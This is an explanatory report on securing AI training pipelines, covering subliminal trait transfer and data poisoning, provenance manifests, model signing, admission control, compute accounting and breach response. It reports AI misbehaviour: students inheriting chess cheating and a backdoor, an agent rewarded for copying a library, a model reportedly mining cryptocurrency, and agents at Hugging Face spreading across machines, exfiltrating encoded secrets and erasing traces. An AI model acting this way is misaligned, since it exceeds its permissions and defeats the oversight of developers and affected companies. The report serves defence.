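Developers also train models on text that other models have written. They might expect such data to be safer because no stranger wrote it, and they can filter it for anything suspicious. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through text with no visible connection to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

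1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes names cats much more often than before.

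Number sequences can pass on harmful traits as well as a fondness for cats. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher model that cheated in a chess program instead of trying to win by the rules. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without this training. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers cheated in at most 7.3%. A backdoor also passed partly from teacher to student. One teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, and its student did so for 23.5% of such prompts but never for prompts with male names.

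Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. Their students inherited traits only when trained with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adjusts a small set of added parameters. When the researchers adjusted the whole model, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt, the text placed before a user's question. Before training, one student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt.

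Dubiński and colleagues also trained their students with LoRA, so the chess and French results don't refute this objection. But LoRA is in common use, and developers who rely on it could still be exposed even if the effect is limited to LoRA. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI models they fine-tuned through the company's own service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains those results too.

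A model's ancestry matters for record-keeping. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits pass most consistently between models that come from the same original model, although broader sets of questions can carry them between models with different origins. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned this effect into a poisoning attack that survived 11 defences applied to the data, whichever model had written the data.

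If a developer discovers that a model cheats, a record of which model wrote each dataset identifies every dataset that model produced and every student model trained on them. The record doesn't reveal hidden traits on its own. It takes almost no effort to make when the text is new, but it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

The same goes for reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts at a task become its training data. OpenAI's training rewarded an agent that had copied a library it was supposed to recreate. A developer could work out how far such a mistake had spread if it had a record of which attempts shaped each version of the model and which scoring program rewarded them.

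### Building the record

Suppose a small company trains a coding assistant on 1,024 files. Some hold answers from a public forum, others contain licensed code, and the rest are exercises that a model wrote. The company can build its record in six steps:

1. When a file arrives, record its source, the date and its licence. For generated text, add the exact version of the model that wrote it and the original model that one came from.
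2. Compute a digest of the file before anyone cleans or converts it.
3. Combine the digests and descriptions of all the files into one digest, called the root.
4. Sign the root.
5. For every filter or transformation, log the root before it, the exact version of the filtering code, its settings, and the root after it. Whoever ran the step signs the entry.
6. After training, sign a statement that links the final data root, the commit of the training code, the settings, the starting model and the digest of the finished weights, the files that hold the model's parameters.

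The list of files with their descriptions and digests is called a manifest. Two of its entries might look like this:

| Field | Forum answers | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Address of each page | The company's own generation job |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | 9 March 2026 |
| Licence | The forum's terms | The model provider's terms |
| Generating model | Unknown | Exact version and original model |
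| Digest of the raw file | 41ab… | d07e… |

The forum entry is marked "unknown" because users may have pasted in answers from a chatbot, so the company can't support a claim of "none".

The NSA guidance similarly recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes to the data, so that no single party can alter the data undetected. The original data should be signed, and each revision should be signed by the person who made it. Someone who crops an image or rewrites a text for lasting use should save the result as a new entry instead of overwriting the old one. The training job should verify the database when it loads the data. If the check fails, the guidance recommends aborting the training and auditing the whole database.

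Step 5 lets a reviewer run the filter again on the raw files and check whether the result has the same root. If a language model does the filtering, its decisions may vary between runs, so the log should also list the digest of each removed file. The filtering code needs as much protection as the data, because someone who changes it can let poisoned files through without altering them. Changes to the code should therefore need the two approvals that a careful project requires for sensitive paths.

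A licence dispute or a privacy request may force the company to delete a file. The company can keep the file's digest and description, and the signed root will still verify, but nobody can inspect the file again or repeat the training exactly.

### One digest for a million files

A simple way to get one digest for a dataset is to join all the files and hash the result. Anyone who wants to check a single file would then need all the others too. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining digests in pairs. With four files, whose digests are *h*₁ to *h*₄, and with ‖ meaning "followed by", the calculation is:

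- *a* = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)
- *b* = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)
- root = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*)

To prove that the third file belongs to the dataset, the company supplies the file together with *h*₄ and *a*. The verifier computes *h*₃ from the file, then *b*, then the root, and compares this root with the signed one. If anyone has changed the file, *h*₃ and every digest above it will be different.

Each level of the tree has half as many digests as the one below. The company's 1,024 files need ten levels of pairing, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a proof for one file contains ten digests, or 320 bytes with SHA-256. For a billion files, a proof contains 30 digests and takes less than a kilobyte, while a plain list of all the digests would fill 32 gigabytes. A training job can therefore check each file as it loads, and an auditor can check one disputed document without seeing the rest of a confidential collection.

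An ordinary Merkle proof can show that a file is in the dataset, but not that it is absent. To prove absence, the company can sort the digests before building the tree, then reveal the two adjacent digests between which the missing one would fall. This rules out only an exact copy, because adding a single space to a document changes its digest.

### Signing the model and listing its ingredients

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives as one reason to sign models that the people who use a model often have no contact with those who trained it. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool from the foundation that signs models of any format and size, using Sigstore certificates, self-signed certificates or ordinary key pairs. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that a user who verifies a model with Sigstore states whose signature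 she expects, so a valid signature from somebody else is not enough.

OpenSSF has since standardized the signature format as OpenSSF Model Signing. Its *Case Study* (2025) reports that two large model collections, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, have integrated the standard.

A signature on a model's weights protects them on the way to the user, but doesn't show where the training data came from. Sharif makes this criticism of Sigstore's model signatures in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

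A bill of materials for AI fills part of that gap. It lists a model's components, such as its datasets, the model it started from, the software and the licences. Developers may have a legal duty to document their data anyway. Two common formats for the list are CycloneDX and SPDX, but Sharif objects that both record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. A publisher can sign the document, but this proves only who wrote the list. If the list also includes the root of each dataset, anyone who holds the data can check whether it is the same data.

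Other groups want to make these descriptions harder to alter. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, aims for tamper-proof metadata records in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies signed credentials, first developed for photographs and other media, to datasets and models. The NSA guidance also recommends such credentials but warns that they don't establish whether the content is true.

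The bill of materials is most useful when somebody discovers that a dataset was poisoned, because people can search it for the models trained on that dataset and any later models built on those. The NSA guidance recommends that suppliers go further and certify that their data contained nothing known to be compromised. The word "known" matters to buyers, since a supplier could honestly sign that certificate for a dataset with 250 undiscovered bad documents.

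### Substitution and poison at the source

| Event | Would the signed record catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps a file in storage after the company signed the root | Yes, the digest no longer matches |
| Someone slips extra examples into the training folder | Yes, if the training job refuses files that are not in the manifest |
| The new owner of an expired domain changes a listed page | Yes, if the compilers of the list recorded a digest |
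| An attacker edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot | No, the digest fits the edited page |
| A stranger posts poisoned comments before the first collection | No, but the source entry helps to find related ones |
| A model passes on a hidden trait through generated data | No, but the record shows which other datasets it wrote |
| The developer signs a false statement about the training data | No |

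For lists of web addresses, the fix is fairly simple. Carlini and colleagues supplied patches that added digest checks to the most popular download program. But a strict check also rejects harmless images that a site has merely recompressed, so the user loses that data.

The NSA guidance acknowledges that pages a developer collects directly from the web have no earlier, trusted version to compare with. It suggests accepting information only if it appears on many different sites. This would be a poor rule for pretraining text, because most original writing appears in one place, though it may work for the caption of a well-known photograph. The guidance also advises organisations that can't check web data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust.

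Sites with moderators can also take snapshots of pages in random order, or hold back new edits long enough for someone to review them. Both measures force an attacker to keep malicious text in place for longer, which gives moderators more time to find it, as a waiting period does for malicious packages. Neither measure stops an edit that looks correct to a moderator.

The record helps the defender even when data was poisoned at its source. Anthropic points out that attackers have to choose their documents first, while the defender can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. A developer who has kept the files and their sources can search them again whenever researchers learn to recognise a new kind of poison, which isn't possible for a developer who kept only the finished model.

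Because no record guarantees clean data, Hu and colleagues think controlling what the agent does is the more practical defence. A sandbox with few permissions limits the damage from a backdoor just as it does from a prompt injection.

### Datasets that run code

Some dataset formats, such as Python's pickle, can contain instructions that run when a program loads the file. Other datasets come with a script that fetches or converts the data, or with a configuration file whose contents the loading software interprets as code. In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code in Hugging Face's production systems through a script route and a configuration route. Hugging Face then closed both.

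A poisoned example needs a whole training run to take effect, but code in a dataset takes effect at once, with whatever access the loading job has. Signatures help only if the loader checks them before it opens the file. A developer can treat the file like any unreviewed program:

1. Check its digest without opening it.
2. Open it in a sandbox that has no keys and no network connection.
3. Convert it to a format that holds only data, such as JSON or Parquet.
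4. Log the conversion and add the new file to the manifest.
5. Let the training job load only the converted file.

A data-only file may still contain poisoned text, and a flaw in the program that reads it could let an attacker run code, so that program needs regular updates. Some model files also use pickle, so loading them can run an attacker's code too. A company that starts from someone else's model should prefer a format that stores only the parameters.

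### Proving what a model was trained on

Step 6 of the company's record is a signed statement that certain data produced certain weights. The signature identifies who made the statement, but the company could have trained on other data. An outsider can't check whether the statement is true by looking at the weights, and repeating the training would cost as much as the original.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose a check that takes less computation. The developer fixes the random order of the data in advance, in a way that makes later changes detectable, and saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A verifier then picks a few stretches between checkpoints, retrains the model on the data listed for each stretch, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier can also test whether the model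 predicts the listed documents unusually well at the next checkpoint, as models do with text they have just trained on. If the model never trained on a listed document, the checkpoint won't show that improvement.

Small additions are much harder to detect. Suppose the training is divided into 10,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 100 of them, using about 1% of the original computation. If the developer, or someone who has broken into its systems, put 250 unlisted documents into a single stretch, the verifier has a 1% chance of repeating that stretch. If each document is in a different stretch, the chance of repeating at least one affected stretch rises to 92%, but the verifier then has to notice the effect of a single document. Large training runs rarely give exactly the same numbers twice, because the chips may add up rounded values in a different order. The comparison must therefore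 allow for small differences, which could hide the effect of the extra document.

The verifier also needs the data, the code and the checkpoints, which most developers keep secret. A Merkle tree lets the developer reveal only the files for the chosen stretches, but the verifier still sees those files and the weights.

Such proofs are better suited to large claims, for example that a model never trained on a certain collection of a million medical records. Controlling which files the training job can read is a more practical way to keep out an addition as small as 250 documents.

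## Admitting only traceable jobs to computing clusters, and tracing back after an incident

A signed list of training files keeps out an unlisted file only if something blocks jobs that would read that file. On a shared cluster, the scheduler can do this because every normal job passes through it. This is a form of admission control, which allows a job to start only if it meets a stated policy.

Suppose the company with 1,024 training files wants to train its coding assistant. An engineer asks the cluster for 64 processors for two days. Before starting the job, the cluster makes four checks:

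1. Program: the digest of the container image matches a build attestation that names the company's repository, its build job and a commit that reviewers approved.
2. Settings: the command, its options and its permissions come from a reviewed file.
3. Data: the dataset's root matches the signed manifest, and the starting model has a valid signature from the expected publisher.
4. Identity: the engineer, or the agent acting for her, may run this kind of job on this many processors.

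If all four pass, the cluster gives the job a short-lived credential and signs a record of who started it, which code and data it uses, which processors it runs on and for how long.

The second check is easy to overlook, but it matters because a genuine image can still do damage if it runs with the wrong settings. According to noze, the pod at Hugging Face that had access to its host's files let an agent spread to eleven machines. A policy that checked only signatures would have admitted that pod if it used a signed image.

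### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google built an early large system of this kind. Its cluster manager, Borg, launches more than four billion containers a week, according to Google Cloud. Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) controls which of these jobs may run. In a December 2019 white paper, Google presented BAB as protection against insider risk, which includes an outsider using an employee's stolen credentials. An agent misusing an employee's account poses much the same problem.

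Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, explains how the check works. Each job runs under a service identity, and each service has a policy for the code and settings that may use its identity. The default policy has three requirements:

- Google can trace the container image back to readable source code through signed build provenance.
- The code comes from a specified place in Google's repository, which generally means that someone other than the author has reviewed it.
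- The settings have gone through the same process, so nobody can change a command's options at the last moment.

When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller uses BAB to check whether the job meets the policy, even if the person is otherwise allowed to start it. The controller completes this check before issuing the certificate that the job uses to identify itself to other services. A program started outside Borg would therefore lack a certificate of its own, and services that hold user data should refuse its requests. However, it might still steal a certificate from a legitimate job on the same machine.

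BAB also checks running jobs at least once a day against the latest version of their policies. If a job no longer complies, BAB alerts the service's owners.

Most of Google's teams already used the same code repository, review process and build system, an advantage that other organisations may lack. Google advises others to introduce the requirements one at a time. Its reviews of outside code are weaker, because it often can't apply the same controls to every change that external developers make. The long use of BAB at this scale shows that the check is practical, but Google gives no figures for attacks that BAB has stopped, so how much harm it prevents is unknown.

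### Admission control in Kubernetes

Google later offered a similar check to customers who run Kubernetes. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* argues that checking who is deploying a program is not enough, because an authorised developer can bypass the tests by accident or on purpose.

Other tools can add such a check to any Kubernetes cluster. As Kubernetes (2023) describes the process, an administrator writes a policy and marks the part of the cluster it covers. When someone requests a new pod there, an admission controller verifies the image's signature before the cluster downloads the image. Kyverno, a policy program for Kubernetes, refuses unsigned images and pins each accepted image to its digest. Its *ImageValidatingPolicy* can check attestations as well as signatures.

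The attestations matter because a signature may prove less than the cluster's owner wants to know. According to Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026), the signature on one of the project's own images shows that the image went through the official promotion process, but not how it was built or from which source. Provenance can show this, but few people check it because they would have to know what to expect for every project. The project's solution is a signed summary of the verification, which a cluster can check as a single statement. The cluster's owner then relies on whoever made the summary.

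Developers sign and verify container images but almost never do so for AI models, according to DevConf.CZ's *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster* (2026). Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that adds a small verification step to a pod. If the model's files fail the check, the main program doesn't start.

The tool was an early version when Sigstore described it, and it checks only pods created with a particular label. An agent that writes its own job request could omit the label, so a second policy has to refuse jobs without it. The files must also be read-only, or someone could replace them between the check and their use. A similar step could check a dataset against its signed manifest.

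Google (2025) recommends verifying a model's signature every time someone uses the model, including as the starting point for another training run. The signature is reliable only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, because a compromised system could sign a bad model.

Long jobs need checks while they run. *Image signing and provenance*, a guide to Kubernetes, warns that Kyverno verifies an image's signature when someone creates or updates a pod, but not while the pod runs. A training job might run for three weeks after a single check. If the company revokes the signing key on the second day, the job will continue unless something checks it again. At Google, BAB rechecks jobs while they run.

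### Research code that changes every hour

A researcher may edit an experiment ten times in a day, and waiting for a colleague to review each version would be impractical. Google acknowledges this problem and exempts some machine-learning development from human review before deployment. It uses "alternative controls" instead, but does not describe them. An AI developer has to take this exception seriously, because its research jobs may use expensive processors and valuable model weights.

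Code can be traceable without being reviewed, and Google's policies treat these as separate requirements. For some services without sensitive data, Google requires only that the code be traceable, and it keeps the source code for at least 18 months even if nobody submits it to the main repository. A research cluster could do the same automatically. When a researcher starts a job, the submission tool would save the exact code, compute its digest and sign the record with her identity. This would take seconds and let investigators see later what ran.

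The record doesn't make the code safe, so the job's access should depend on how much review the code has had. A developer might use rules like these:

| Job | Review of the code | Access | Computing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick experiment | None, but the cluster saves the exact code | Test data; no keys or outside network | 8 processors for 4 hours |
| Large research run | One person other than the author | Listed datasets; may write only its own results | A budget that a named person approves |
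| Training a model for release | Two people, as for other sensitive code | Signed data and a signed starting model | A budget that a named person approves |

The computing limit has to apply to a person's total use, including use by her agents. Otherwise an agent could start a hundred quick experiments and get 800 processors. Someone should also review the code that made a model in a quick experiment before that model becomes the starting point for a released one, because without that review, unreviewed code could affect the released model.

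### Emergencies and administrators

An admission check can delay an urgent repair when a service has failed. Google lets developers override BAB in an emergency if they give a reason. BAB saves a reference to the exact code and notifies both the central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check then looks for emergency jobs that are still running.

An agent can write a convincing reason for an override as easily as a person can. The override should therefore require a person to touch a hardware key, and the job should stop after a few hours unless someone renews it.

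Administrators are harder to control because Kubernetes usually stores its admission policies in the cluster itself, where anyone with full rights over the cluster can delete or weaken them. According to noze, the agents at Hugging Face got such rights because a provisioning error had put a shared account in the most powerful group.

Some controllers are set to admit jobs when the checking service doesn't respond, so an attacker can get around the check by crashing that service. Someone with administrator access to a single machine can also avoid the check by starting a program there without going through the scheduler.

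Google treats any change to a BAB policy as a code change that needs review. A Kubernetes team can do something similar by keeping its policies in a protected repository and having a separate system compare them with the live cluster. That system should send its alerts somewhere the cluster's administrators can't delete them. The alerts make a change visible but may not prevent it, so measuring computing use without relying on the scheduler also helps.

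### An independent account of computing use

The developer can compare the total time that processors were busy with the total time that the signed job records account for. The busy time is taken from power meters or activity counters that the cluster's administrators can't edit.

Suppose the meters show that 1,000 processors were busy all day, which makes 24,000 processor-hours, but the job records account for only 23,280. The 720 unrecorded hours are 3% of the total, equal to 30 processors running all day.

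A hidden job is only one possible explanation. Technicians may have tested new machines, or a job may have crashed before the cluster could close its record. Clocks may disagree, and an idle processor may look busy to a badly calibrated meter. Splitting the gap by machine and hour can help to tell these apart:

| Where the 720 hours are | A likely place to look first |
|---|---|
| About 43 minutes on each of the 1,000 processors | Start-up work, routine tests or meter errors |
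| All day on the same 30 processors | A program that started without the scheduler |
| Two hours at night on 360 processors | Maintenance, or an emergency job with no record |

Checking only the total would miss smaller uses. If the gap normally varies between 2% and 4%, a hidden job on five processors adds 120 hours, or 0.5%, which is too small to distinguish from the usual variation. But a single processor that is busy all day without a job record is easy to see in the figures for each machine.

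The comparison can't detect unauthorised work that runs inside an approved job. The model ROME reportedly mined cryptocurrency inside its own training system, so a signed record of the training job would have covered the hours it used. At Hugging Face, the agents first ran code inside dataset workers that were already running. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how they turned such workers into reusable infrastructure. Those hours would have been counted as dataset processing.

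To find disguised use, the developer has to check whether a job did as much work as its computing time should allow. If a training run normally processes 10,000 documents a second, diverting 3% of its computing power would reduce this to about 9,700, a drop that ordinary variation could easily hide. The count also covers only the developer's own hardware, so OpenAI's meters could not have shown its agents starting pods at Hugging Face.

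### Revoking keys and finding what they touched

After a breach, investigators should first cut off the intruder while keeping a copy of the evidence. They should revoke every key that a compromised job could have read, because they may not know which ones the intruder took. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution.

A simple search of the logs can miss much of what was stolen. The agents at Hugging Face had encoded the data they sent out, and noze reports that such a search recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding.

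Stolen keys may also belong to another organisation. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials OpenAI had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

A slow response to one breach can allow others to follow. According to GitLab's *Pipeline security lessons from March supply chain incidents* (2026), attackers compromised Trivy on 19 March. Many projects run this security scanner on their build servers, and the altered version collected keys from those servers. Five days later, the attackers used keys from one of the servers to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models.

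Investigators next list everything the suspect identity signed, changed, built or started, and then everything that used the results. The search should begin at the earliest time the intruder could have had the key, which may be months before anyone saw it misused. Suppose a thief could have used a data-filtering key for a week, during which the key signed twelve filter runs. The job records show that nine fed only experiments that the company has since deleted. The other three fed two models, one of which the company has released. Investigators can start with those three runs instead of suspecting every model trained since the theft.

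Such a search needs logs that the intruder couldn't reach. Swarm traces reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to remove traces of their work. Hugging Face still recovered a log of their actions and used AI to analyse it in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own servers. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

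### Restoring software and deciding whether to retrain

Investigators should compare each published release with the digest recorded when it was made, because a version number alone doesn't show whether the code has changed. In the Trivy attack, the intruders redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of one component to malicious code, so users who requested an existing version received the malicious code instead. Its digest would not have matched the one recorded for the original release.

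The registry's own signature is a poor substitute for this record. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) points out that a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same registry signature as a genuine one. The project therefore needs its own list of releases that records which job made each one. A release missing from the list is suspect even if its signature is valid.

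If anything is wrong or uncertain, the team should rebuild from a version that predates the intrusion, on new machines and with new keys. It must also fix the flaw that let the intruder in, since the older version will probably still contain it.

Models are harder to restore because training can cost so much. The decision depends largely on what the records can rule out:

| What investigators find | What to do |
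|---|---|
| Code, data and weights all match records that the intruder couldn't change | Keep the model |
| Only the finished weights differ from the signed digest | Restore the signed copy |
| Altered code or data entered at a known point in training | Resume from the last verified checkpoint before that point |
| Altered data was present from the start | Train again from the beginning |
| Nobody can tell whether the data changed | Train again, or keep the model away from sensitive work |

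Suppose a company trained a model for 30 days on 1,000 processors, using 720,000 processor-hours. It knows from its records that a poisoned file entered the training data on day 21, and it has a signed checkpoint from the end of day 20. It can remove the file and repeat the last ten days from that checkpoint, which takes 240,000 processor-hours. If it doesn't know when the file entered, it may have to repeat all 30 days.

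Testing the suspect model is cheaper but can't rule out a backdoor, since ability tests did not reveal the ones that Hu and colleagues planted. The company also has to trace any models trained on the suspect model's output.

### What Hugging Face could check

Because the agents had gained write access to source code, Hugging Face had to check whether they had tampered with its software. According to noze, the review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, and the published container images and packages matched the expected digests. This finding presumably does not count the draft pull request that the agents opened.

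Checking the commit history catches tampering that checking package digests misses, and vice versa. If the agents had altered the source before an official build, the package would have matched its recorded digest, but the commit history would have shown the change. If they had replaced a finished package, its digest would not have matched, even though the commit history looked normal.

Without a reliable history, Hugging Face would have had to read its current code for signs of tampering, with no trusted version for comparison. Without the digests, it could have scanned its published packages for known malware but could not have shown that they were the ones it had built. It would probably have had to rebuild and republish them all to be confident in them. The agents had also read an internal database, and Hugging Face could rule out bulk copying only because it had the network logs.

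These conclusions still rest on Hugging Face's own report. No outside investigator had confirmed it when noze reviewed it, although Hugging Face had said it was working with forensic specialists. The comparison is also reliable only if the agents could not change the expected digests, and noze does not say where Hugging Face kept them.

In its first public statement, on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, and that its container images and packages were "verified clean". The second claim is stronger because it requires a trustworthy record to compare the files with, while a company can make the first after any search that finds nothing.

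## Checking that the measures are in place

A company can truthfully say that it signs its releases even if none of its systems would reject an unsigned one. An auditor, buyer or official learns more by trying to get something past the checks. These five tests follow the chain from a code change to a released model:

| Test | Passing result | What can look like a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a harmless unsigned change | The platform refuses to merge it because the signature is missing | An unrelated failed test blocks the change, while nothing checks signatures |
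| Alter one byte of a dataset file, then start a training job on it | The job stops before training and names the file | The log reports a valid signature on the list of files, but nothing has recomputed the files' digests |
| Request a job whose code nobody has reviewed | The cluster refuses before any of the code runs | The cluster records a violation but starts the job anyway |
| Present a revoked key | Every service that used to accept the key refuses it | The main login refuses the key, but tokens issued with it earlier still work |
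| Ask for everything that went into a released model, within one working day | Staff produce signed records whose digests match the stored files | Staff produce a list of names and version numbers that nobody can compare with the files |

After each request that the server should refuse, the auditor should send a valid one that is otherwise identical, because a crashed server refuses everything. The requests should come from an ordinary account, since administrators can often bypass the rules. The auditor should also choose the file and the model, use a copy of the dataset and a key made for the test, and keep the request, the response and the log entry.

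Another test is to stop the signature check from running, since GitHub treats a skipped check as a pass. Kainan and Hershman note that on GitLab, another code-hosting platform, the check can block a merge only if it is part of the pipeline that must succeed before the merge.

### Checks that are switched on but check little

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies a setting in pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages. The setting makes pnpm refuse a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence of its origin, such as provenance. This can expose a thief who uploads a package directly with a stolen key.

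The study found 4,516 public repositories that use the setting, but 37.1% of them exempt some releases. In 290 repositories, the exemption covers every version of a package. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a popular library. A project that exempts every version of axios would accept them.

Some repositories also combine two time limits in a way that cancels the check. One limit makes pnpm wait until a release reaches a minimum age before installing it, and the other exempts releases older than a cutoff from the check. If both are seven days, a release becomes exempt as soon as pnpm may install it. Of the 588 repositories with both limits, 157 had a cutoff no longer than the wait, so pnpm checked only packages that were exempt from waiting. The settings page would still show the check as active, so an auditor should also ask for the exemptions and time limits.

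A signature can also cover too few files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings that accompany a model, and notes that developers often sign the weights but not these files. Signing the whole release, and verifying it when the model runs, prevents the attack. An auditor can look for this gap by altering one byte of a template, as well as one byte of the weights, and checking that verification fails each time.

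The auditor must also check the files that the machine will load. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used system for running models. If a model is in ordinary cloud storage, KServe downloads it after the cluster has admitted the job, so an admission check does not cover the weights. The auditor should therefore alter the file in storage and see whether the model still starts.

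A single refusal may also be luck if the loader checks only a sample of the files. If it checks a random 10% of 1,024 files, one altered file has about a 90% chance of getting through. To have a 95% chance of catching that file, the loader would have to check 973 files, so it may as well check them all.

### Tracing a release back to its inputs

The time limit in the last test matters because a company that discovers poisoned data has to find the affected models quickly. Staff might reconstruct a model's history correctly in three weeks, but people would be using the model in the meantime.

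At the company with 1,024 training files, the auditor could start by computing the digest of the published weights and comparing it with the one in the signed training statement. She could then pick ten files, ask for proof that each belongs to the dataset, and ask who reviewed the filtering code. Staff should be able to answer from stored records.

The trace often breaks when somebody compresses the model. Many people run a quantized copy, which stores each parameter in fewer bits so the model fits on an ordinary computer. A third party often makes this copy, and the developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover it. The third party can sign the copy, but that signature doesn't prove the copy came from the original.

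*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 that contained a model file recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate the file exactly, partly because the format has no field for details such as compiler settings.

The files may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. The published information wasn't enough to reproduce the standard 4-bit files. After they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five on another. A supplier who fails this part of the test may therefore have done nothing wrong, but the auditor can't tell whether the file was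 altered.

Software packages have a similar problem. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four registries using only public information. They counted a rebuild as a match if it differed from the published package only in harmless ways, such as changed dates or documentation. For npm packages without attestations, 50.9% of rebuilds finished and 52.9% of those matched, or about 27% overall. For npm packages with attestations, about 53% matched overall.

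The attestations themselves explain little of that difference. When the researchers ignored them and searched for the source by other means, the result for the same packages fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Projects that publish attestations apparently also have more orderly builds.

An attestation can name the wrong version of the source. Some release jobs change files, commit the changes and then build the package. The provenance may name the commit that started the job instead of the one that the job built. The signature is then valid and the named commit may have passed review, but the package was built from different source. Usually only the version number differs, but to confirm this the auditor has to rebuild the package or compare its files with the source.

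### How much is signed

Published adoption figures differ mainly because researchers count different things. Solarin and colleagues looked at the latest version of packages across whole registries, including many that few people use. Santos-Grueiro sampled packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026.

*Claimed or Attested?* (2026) searched 5.87 billion commits for any signature, valid or not. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) counted correct signatures on 869,437 commits. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) searched the descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face for the names of training datasets.

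| What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
|---|---:|---|
| Packages with signed provenance or a similar publishing record, by registry | 2.0% to 6.6% | Solarin and colleagues |
| Popular npm packages with signed provenance, among those that release regularly | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Randomly chosen npm packages with signed provenance, among those that release regularly | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
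| Commits with any signature | 17.6% | *Claimed or Attested?* |
| GitHub commits with a correct signature | 33.3% | *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* |
| Hugging Face models that name their training datasets | 7.1% | *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* |

The 51.4% figure is probably the best guide for a buyer whose product depends mostly on popular npm packages. But a project can stop publishing provenance. Of 188 npm and PyPI packages that had published a stable release with provenance or an attestation, 19 later published one without it.

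The 33.3% figure overstates how many people sign their work because it includes commits that GitHub signed automatically. Excluding commits made by bots or through GitHub's website, fewer than 20% of committers had any correctly signed commits.

Visible signs of an agent's involvement are rarer still. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) found signs of AI in 8.4% of 23,237 pull requests, though the share was 68.8% in one project, the database ClickHouse. The overall figure is a lower bound on AI involvement, since some agents' work carries no mark.

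NVIDIA says it signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, but that doesn't show how many users check the signatures.

### How often anyone verifies

Verification is harder to count than signing, because a signature stays with the file while a check on a user's machine usually leaves no public record. The available evidence is indirect, but it suggests few automated systems verify what they install.

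*Nothing Breaks* (2026) searched 711,923 file changes made by coding agents. Of the 9,659 that affected release or CI automation, only 23 mentioned a program that verifies signatures. None of the 23 removed a check or made it optional, and seven added one. A project may verify signatures in files that the agents didn't edit, so these counts don't show what share of projects verify them.

No assistant ran a verification command in Shan's experiment, which also suggests that verification is rare. Kliukovkin reports that signing by model producers is well under way, but that people must still check signatures manually when a server downloads a model. A proposal to build this check into KServe was still under review when he wrote.

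An auditor should ask a supplier for an example of a recent refusal, with its log entry. If the system has never refused anything, the one-byte test can show whether it would.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to Kainan and Hershman, a 2026 amendment set their start date as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I.

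Providers of high-risk systems will have to make them record events automatically and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them. These duties cover high-risk systems in use and don't automatically extend to an agent that helped write another product. They also don't define a format for agents' logs. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, so these articles don't determine what the developers of those models must sign.

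| Text | Status | What it asks for | Signing or provenance |
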